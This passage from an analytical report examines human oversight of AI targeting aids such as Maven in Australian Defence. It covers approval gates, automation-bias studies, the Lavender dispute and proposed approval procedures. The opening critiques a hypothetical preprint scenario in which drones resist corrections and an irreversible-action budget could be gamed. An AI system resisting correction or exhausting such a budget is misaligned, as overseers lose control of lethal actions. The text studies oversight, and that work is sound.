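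The scenario's events and scores are invented, the preprint reports no experiments, and Sahoo acknowledges that the measures need calibration against real data. Calibration matters because the score depends on the chosen target. The scenario compares the drones' response to corrections with a target of 1 at the start, but 0.6 when the drone resists. With a target of 1 throughout, the score would have dropped to 0.40, on the edge of the level where each action needs permission.

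The budget for irreversible actions would also be a poor substitute for an approval gate. Sending a weapon-release authorisation uses one unit, and each drone in the scenario has five. If an armed drone had the same budget and no other limits, it could send three authorisations before the score restricted it to reversible actions. An enemy might also deliberately lower the score to make a force restrict its own drones, a risk Sahoo discusses.

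Defence could use a simpler version of the idea with Maven by tracking how often rules block requests, approvals lapse and officers use overrides. A sudden change in any of these would be a reason to investigate, even if no strike had gone wrong.

### How Australian officials describe their controls

Published accounts don't show Defence officials calling their systems deterministic. The closest description is in the article introducing Defence Connect's August 2026 interview with Paul Robards, the chief data integration officer, and Andrew Seedhouse, who heads a division covering space, intelligence and cyber. According to the article, experimental systems run on test ranges with "physical limiters", and office systems stay in firewalled sandboxes until Defence has vetted them. Physical limiters sound like deterministic controls, but the article doesn't explain what they limit.

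According to the article, AI should also rank options for commanders and let them trace each one back to its source data. Traceability helps commanders check a recommendation, but it doesn't block a bad one. The trace may also be incomplete, since a list of source reports doesn't explain why a learned model ranked one option above another.

Major General Vagg told senators about the Maven trial's isolation and disabled AI, but he didn't mention fixed rules or approval gates in the answers iTnews quoted. Chris Crozier, Defence's AI chief, came closer to the subject when he told a parliamentary committee that a good open-source model with an excellent "harness" could deliver a tremendous outcome, and that Defence was focusing on this overall, according to iTnews. A harness is the software that connects a model to an organisation's data and systems, so it is a natural place for permissions and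 rule checks. But Crozier was talking about getting good results from AI, and he didn't say in his published remarks what limits Defence builds into the harness.

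## Whether human final approval controls the decision

A person who approves targets may simply accept what the software recommends, so Palantir's assurance that people approve every target doesn't show how much those people decide. Their influence depends on what they know, how long they have and whether they can realistically refuse. Experiments suggest that even experienced people let many machine errors through.

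### What a real decision requires

Officials often describe a safeguarded system as one with a "human in the loop". DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, objects in *The End of the Loop* that the phrase sets no minimum standard for what the human does. An officer who clicks "approve" a thousand times without looking is still in the loop. DiNapoli also argues that the phrase's meaning depends on which process the loop covers. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but only "on the loop" if the process is keeping a distance from the car in front.

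In *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, Boardman and McNeish of the British defence ministry's research laboratory draw on a NATO study that broke human control into six dimensions: freedom of choice, the ability to change what the system does, time, an understanding of the situation, an understanding of the system, and the ability to predict its behaviour. Each is a matter of degree. People who have a formal role but too little time, understanding or influence have only "nominal human control", and may be blamed for what a machine did when they couldn't affect it.

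For a commander approving a strike, these dimensions come down to four requirements:

- Independent information. The commander can see evidence besides the recommendation, such as the original drone image or a report from a source the model didn't use.
- Time. The commander can examine that evidence and get an answer to at least one question about it.
- Competence. The commander understands the situation and the model's weak points, for example that it confuses missile launchers with cranes.
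- Authority to refuse. The commander can reject a recommendation without proving it wrong, and a refusal doesn't damage their career.

A commander needs experience, time and information to check a recommendation, and having plenty of one doesn't make up for lacking another. An experienced commander with an hour to spare still can't check what a vehicle is if the screen shows only a label and a score. Nadibaidze (2025), drawing on consultations with military, legal and technical experts, warns in *Governing AI Technologies in Military Systems from the Bottom Up* against letting AI narrow people's options until they can only veto or give nominal approval.

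### What the national formulas ask for

Besides the American, British and NATO wordings, many states favour the phrase "meaningful human control". The campaign group Article 36, which shares its name with the treaty provision on weapons reviews, popularised it. The table draws on The Cove and on Boardman and McNeish.

| Formula | Who uses it | What it asks for | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
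| "Appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | United States, in a directive reissued in January 2023 | Weapons designed so that commanders and operators can exercise that judgement | How much judgement is appropriate |
| "Meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement" | United Kingdom, on AI in weapons | Involvement throughout a system's life, at a level that suits its use | Who must check a particular strike, and how |
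| "Appropriate levels of judgment and care" | NATO, in principles revised in July 2024 | Clear human responsibility for the use of AI | What the responsible person must know |
| "Meaningful human control" | 42 states, in a joint statement in September 2025 | In stricter versions, human control over each attack | What makes control meaningful |

The American directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. DiNapoli sees a gap in the rules where AI helps to develop targets, which is much of what Maven does. He wants the Pentagon to adopt meaningful human control as its standard for targeting, and argues that the Pentagon already applies such a standard in a disjointed way. If he is right, countries differ less in practice than their diplomatic dispute over the phrase suggests.

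Australia did not join the 42 states. At the UN talks on autonomous weapons, it has co-sponsored papers with the United States and Britain, and The Cove describes Australia's position as permissive. Defence policy lets each Accountable Officer decide what form human control takes. To give commanders a common standard, The Cove proposes that Defence publish a grid covering five phases of targeting, three speeds of operation and three roles for AI. Each of the 45 combinations would have its own procedure, which the article leaves for Defence to write.

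None of the formulas states how long an approver needs or what they must see, so two forces could adopt the same wording even if one gives its approvers 20 seconds and the other gives them 20 minutes.

### How often people follow wrong advice

Experiments can test whether approvers catch errors. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including Australia. The study appeared in a journal in 2024, but the survey dates from 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, so the respondents had less experience with AI than most people have now.

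Participants had to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds, they saw ten aircraft for seven or ten seconds each, with some features hidden. They gave an answer, and in most rounds they then received advice that supposedly came from an AI or a human analyst. The advice was right or wrong at random, and they could change their answer.

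People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated chance of a change was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount and 16 per cent for those with the most. A moderate background seems to have made people more willing to defer. But about half the advice was right, so these figures show how easily the AI swayed people more than how often it misled them.

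In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Military Academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 per cent of the time and the survey group 9.0 per cent. For only the rounds in which the AI was wrong, and after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores, the estimates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent.

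This is encouraging, but the cadets' result rests on just 20 errors. The cadets were also already much better at the task. They got 77 per cent of the practice aircraft right, while the public got 52 per cent, barely better than guessing. Somebody who is guessing has little reason to resist advice, and a statistical adjustment may not fully remove that difference. The study also cannot separate the effect of West Point's training from the kind of person who goes there.

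Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and conclude that distrust was more common than overtrust. That figure is hard to interpret because the number of trials is about what one would expect if every easy round with AI advice were counted, even those in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer. People who kept a correct answer after the AI confirmed it would then count as having rejected its advice.

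In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants had to tell enemy combatants from civilians in a simulation. They reversed their identifications when a robot adviser disagreed, although it disagreed at random.

Radiologists are a useful comparison for analysts who check Maven's labels, because both examine images and their mistakes can cost lives. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On those 12, accuracy fell from about 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced readers, and from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced ones.

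The cadets did far better than that, perhaps because they could check the aircraft against a guide that showed which features to look for. Reading a mammogram takes more judgement. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, people defer more when an AI's output is harder to verify. An analyst may therefore be good at checking a label such as "tank", but poor at checking a language model's claim that an enemy unit is preparing to withdraw.

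Following AI advice can still be sensible overall. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 study of people reading X-rays, correct AI feedback raised accuracy by 13.4 percentage points and incorrect feedback lowered it by 4.8. On those averages, the AI would have to be wrong nearly three-quarters of the time before its feedback reduced accuracy overall. But an average counts every error equally, and correctly identifying several launchers doesn't make up for striking a school.

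People may also defer less to machines on moral questions. In the field study *Robots in the moral loop*, participants facing military dilemmas often doubted that a computer could understand right and wrong, and none reported following its advice blindly. They might have been less sceptical about a factual claim. An officer could reject a machine's advice on how much civilian harm is acceptable but still accept its count of the civilians in the building.

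### Which remedies work

Experience helps, though not enough to rely on. The most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than the others but still got more than half of those cases wrong. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation in breast imaging, found that more training gave doctors strong protection, but the study was small and the paper calls for larger ones.

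Telling people how well a system has performed in tests has had mixed results. The cadets changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when the researchers described the adviser, human or AI, as extensively tested, and 4.6 per cent when they described it as still in testing. The public hardly distinguished between the two descriptions. A review for sonographers, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, cites a study of chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong advice even after being warned that the system was unreliable.

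Explaining a recommendation doesn't reliably help a person judge it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. In a randomised study described in *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a biased model made clinicians less accurate, and explanations didn't fully correct this.

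The sepsis paper recommends that clinicians make their own assessment before seeing the AI's, practise with deliberately wrong recommendations, and pause when the AI contradicts what they find at the bedside. An officer could do all three. Making an assessment first would at least leave a record of what the officer thought before seeing the advice, but it may not stop the officer from giving up a correct judgment. Everyone in the aircraft experiments answered before seeing the advice, and some still abandoned correct answers.

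Improving the AI can make its remaining errors harder to catch, because people stop looking for mistakes they rarely see. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review that found people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies.

### The dispute over Lavender

The best-known claim about rushed approval in war concerns Lavender, a system the Israeli army has used to help identify suspected militants in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that the army relied on AI-generated target lists on a large scale and that officers approved a recommendation after about 20 seconds.

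The Israeli military acknowledged that Lavender exists but described it as a database that helps human analysts cross-reference intelligence sources and doesn't replace them. The military called the published figures "baseless in fact", according to The Cove. Kahn and colleagues also think the claim that operators had only seconds was probably wrong. Citing later reporting by the Washington Post, they attribute how the army used Lavender to the confidence level its commanders chose to accept.

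If the account of 20-second approvals is right, approvers had time to read a name and a score but not to examine the intelligence behind them. Their approval could have been a harmless formality if analysts had already examined that intelligence, but the safeguard would then have been the analysts' review.

If the military is right that analysts checked the intelligence independently, it should be able to show who checked what. The Cove argues that even on this account, the procedure lacked documentation that could withstand independent review. Kahn and colleagues' reading points to a different problem. If commanders accept a lower level of confidence, more wrong names reach the list, and an approver who correctly follows the commanders' rule will approve many of them.

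Australia could avoid a similar dispute by having its software record which evidence each approver opened and for how long. Those records would show if nobody had opened the evidence, though they wouldn't prove that anyone had thought about it carefully.

### Illustration: 1,000 approvals in 24 hours

Suppose a headquarters has to decide on 1,000 recommended strikes in a day, about the number of targets that US forces struck on the first day of the Iran war. One approver working all 24 hours would have about 86 seconds per strike, and ten working in parallel would have about 14 minutes per strike.

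Fourteen minutes is enough to look at an image, read a report and phone an analyst. But to keep ten people on duty around the clock in eight-hour shifts, the headquarters needs 30 people who are competent and authorized to approve strikes. Each approver also has to know what the others are approving. Otherwise, two of them might each accept a strike on the same street, when either would have refused if they had known the combined danger to civilians.

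Staff needn't give every approval on the day of the strike. They can review fixed targets such as bunkers months ahead, provided somebody checks shortly before the strike that nothing has changed. The public accounts of the Iran strikes don't give the number of approvers or the time they spent, so this arithmetic can't show how carefully the Americans worked.

### Illustration: 50 wrong recommendations

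If 50 of the 1,000 recommendations are wrong, a reviewer who catches 60 per cent of the errors lets 20 pass, while one who catches 30 per cent lets 35 pass. Both detection rates are invented but plausible, given how widely the experimental results vary.

A second reviewer who independently caught 60 per cent of the remaining 20 errors would leave eight. But if both reviewers looked at the same misleading image, the second might catch almost none.

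A more accurate model can let more errors through if its reviewer becomes less careful. If a model made 50 wrong recommendations and the reviewer caught 60 per cent, 20 would pass. If developers then cut the wrong recommendations to 30, but the reviewer relaxed and caught only 30 per cent, 21 would pass. A force would therefore need to test its reviewers again even when an update only makes the model more accurate.

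### Five procedures and what they cost in time

The Cove's article about a commander with ninety seconds to decide offers five procedures for targeting units to try. They are its author's proposal, not Army doctrine, and the article calls them "exemplars only". It doesn't estimate how long the procedures would take, so the times below are rough illustrations.

| Procedure | How it works | Possible cost in time |
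|---|---|---|
| Call-and-response | The operator states the recommendation, its confidence score, the model and the source of the data; the commander acknowledges each | 15 to 20 seconds |
| Bias flag | Staff mark a recommendation if a partner supplied it, the training data is unknown or the model has recently changed | About 5 seconds, plus extra records later |
| Second pair of eyes | Another authority must agree if the expected civilian harm is above a threshold or a partner supplied the recommendation | 1 minute if that person is already following the case; 10 or more if not |
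| Legal officer's script | The legal officer works through five questions with the commander | 30 seconds to several minutes |
| After-action review | The unit records the model, its confidence score, the flags and the checks, and passes the results up the chain | None before the strike; perhaps 30 minutes afterwards |

The legal officer asks for evidence independent of the AI, and also asks whether the expected civilian harm is proportionate and where the data came from. The officer then asks whether Australia's own rules of engagement allow the strike, whatever standard the partner uses. Finally, the officer asks what question the commander would raise with ten more seconds. The answer may reveal a gap that is worth a delay.

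Even at the lowest times in the table, the four procedures before the strike would take 110 seconds in sequence, too long for a ninety-second window. The article suggests a shorter call-and-response for urgent cases, and the second authority could listen while the legal officer asks questions. Starting before the ninety seconds begin would save much more time. An Australian analyst could check the evidence during the sixteen hours the partner's intelligence cell spends on the target.

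The after-action reviews do not delay strikes, but at 30 minutes each, they would take 500 working hours for 1,000 strikes. A busy unit would probably review a sample, plus every flagged strike.

The article reports no trial of the procedures, and some may be less effective than they sound. A commander who hears "confidence 0.94" read aloud might trust the recommendation more. It would help if the operator also said how often the model was right in tests when it gave scores that high. The second authority and the legal script offer the most protection, because they bring in another person who can object and ask for evidence from outside the AI. They are also the slowest, so units in a hurry will be tempted to drop them first.

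### The argument that control doesn't require final approval

Wood (2026), of Hamburg University of Technology, argues that people can control a weapon even if it selects and attacks targets without anyone approving the attack at the time. He gives the example of a smart thermostat. The owner controls the temperature by choosing the setting, and the thermostat then makes adjustments all day without further approval.

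Wood's military example is an anti-tank weapon that can distinguish tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. A responsible commander would keep it away from farms and building sites, or use it at night when civilian machines are parked. The commander can also limit the area and duration of the search, require several sensors to agree, and load a list of markings that the weapon must not attack. Wood argues that if the commander understands the weapon well enough to foresee what it will do, its attacks carry out the commander's intention. The weapon may still hit the wrong thing, as may a soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which the enemy is firing.

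Wood adds that a rule requiring direct human control over every attack would ban missile-defence systems that forces have used for decades. Boardman and McNeish likewise accept that control set in advance may be the only feasible kind when an enemy jams communications or a defence has to react faster than people can. Wood says that his argument assumes competent commanders acting in good faith, excludes weapons that learn in the field, and isn't a general endorsement of autonomous weapons.

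Wood is more worried about decision-support systems such as Maven than about autonomous weapons. Before launching an autonomous weapon, a commander has to think about the target, the surroundings and what could go wrong. With a decision-support system, the machine's recommendation may come first and shape everything the person thinks afterwards. Wood calls this "will-offloading". In his view, someone who habitually defers to the software has no meaningful control, even if they approve every strike.

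The experiments on automation bias support that worry, but they don't show that setting limits in advance is better. A hurried commander could accept a weapon's default settings as uncritically as an approver accepts a recommendation. The commander may also have chosen the search area because Maven recommended it, which would only move the offloading to an earlier stage. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, agrees that a person at the end of the process may provide only the appearance of control. But she argues that machines influence people's choices throughout the process, so an earlier decision isn't necessarily more independent.

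Limits set in advance also rely on what the commander knew when setting them. A weapon that searches for an hour, unlike a grenade that explodes within seconds, may encounter a refugee convoy that nobody expected. Wood accepts that commanders need more extensive precautions as the time between launch and impact grows. A person giving approval in real time can respond to something that no precaution covered, if they have the information and time to notice it.

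Wood's argument is therefore most convincing for defence against incoming missiles, where a person can add little in the few seconds available. It is much weaker for the planned, long-range strikes that Australia's targeting enterprise will support. Staff usually have time to examine those targets, and they can set limits beforehand as well as require approval at the end.

### Why a trial without AI can't test final approval

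With the AI off, officers in the Australian trial have no model recommendations to refuse. They may be good at questioning targets that colleagues propose, but that is a different skill, because they know which colleagues are careful and can ask them how they reached a conclusion.

Recommendations that testers write by hand are only a partial substitute, because the catch rate also depends on how much officers trust the real model. That trust may take months of mostly correct recommendations to build, so an exercise in the first week could make approvers look more vigilant than they will be later.

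Once the AI is on, Defence could adapt the design of *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), an experiment on medical emergencies. Each participant handled some cases without AI, some with a simulated AI that only summarised information, and some with one that also recommended treatment. Three of the 12 recommendations each participant received were wrong. A military version could show whether officers make better decisions when Maven organises the evidence without recommending an action.

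The current trial can still measure how long a proper check takes. Suppose officers using Maven without AI need six minutes to examine the evidence for a target. A thousand approvals a day would then take 100 working hours, so Defence would need at least five approvers on duty at all times, or 15 people in eight-hour shifts. If it has only three approvers, it will know before it turns on any AI that it can't properly check 1,000 recommendations a day, and can set a lower limit.
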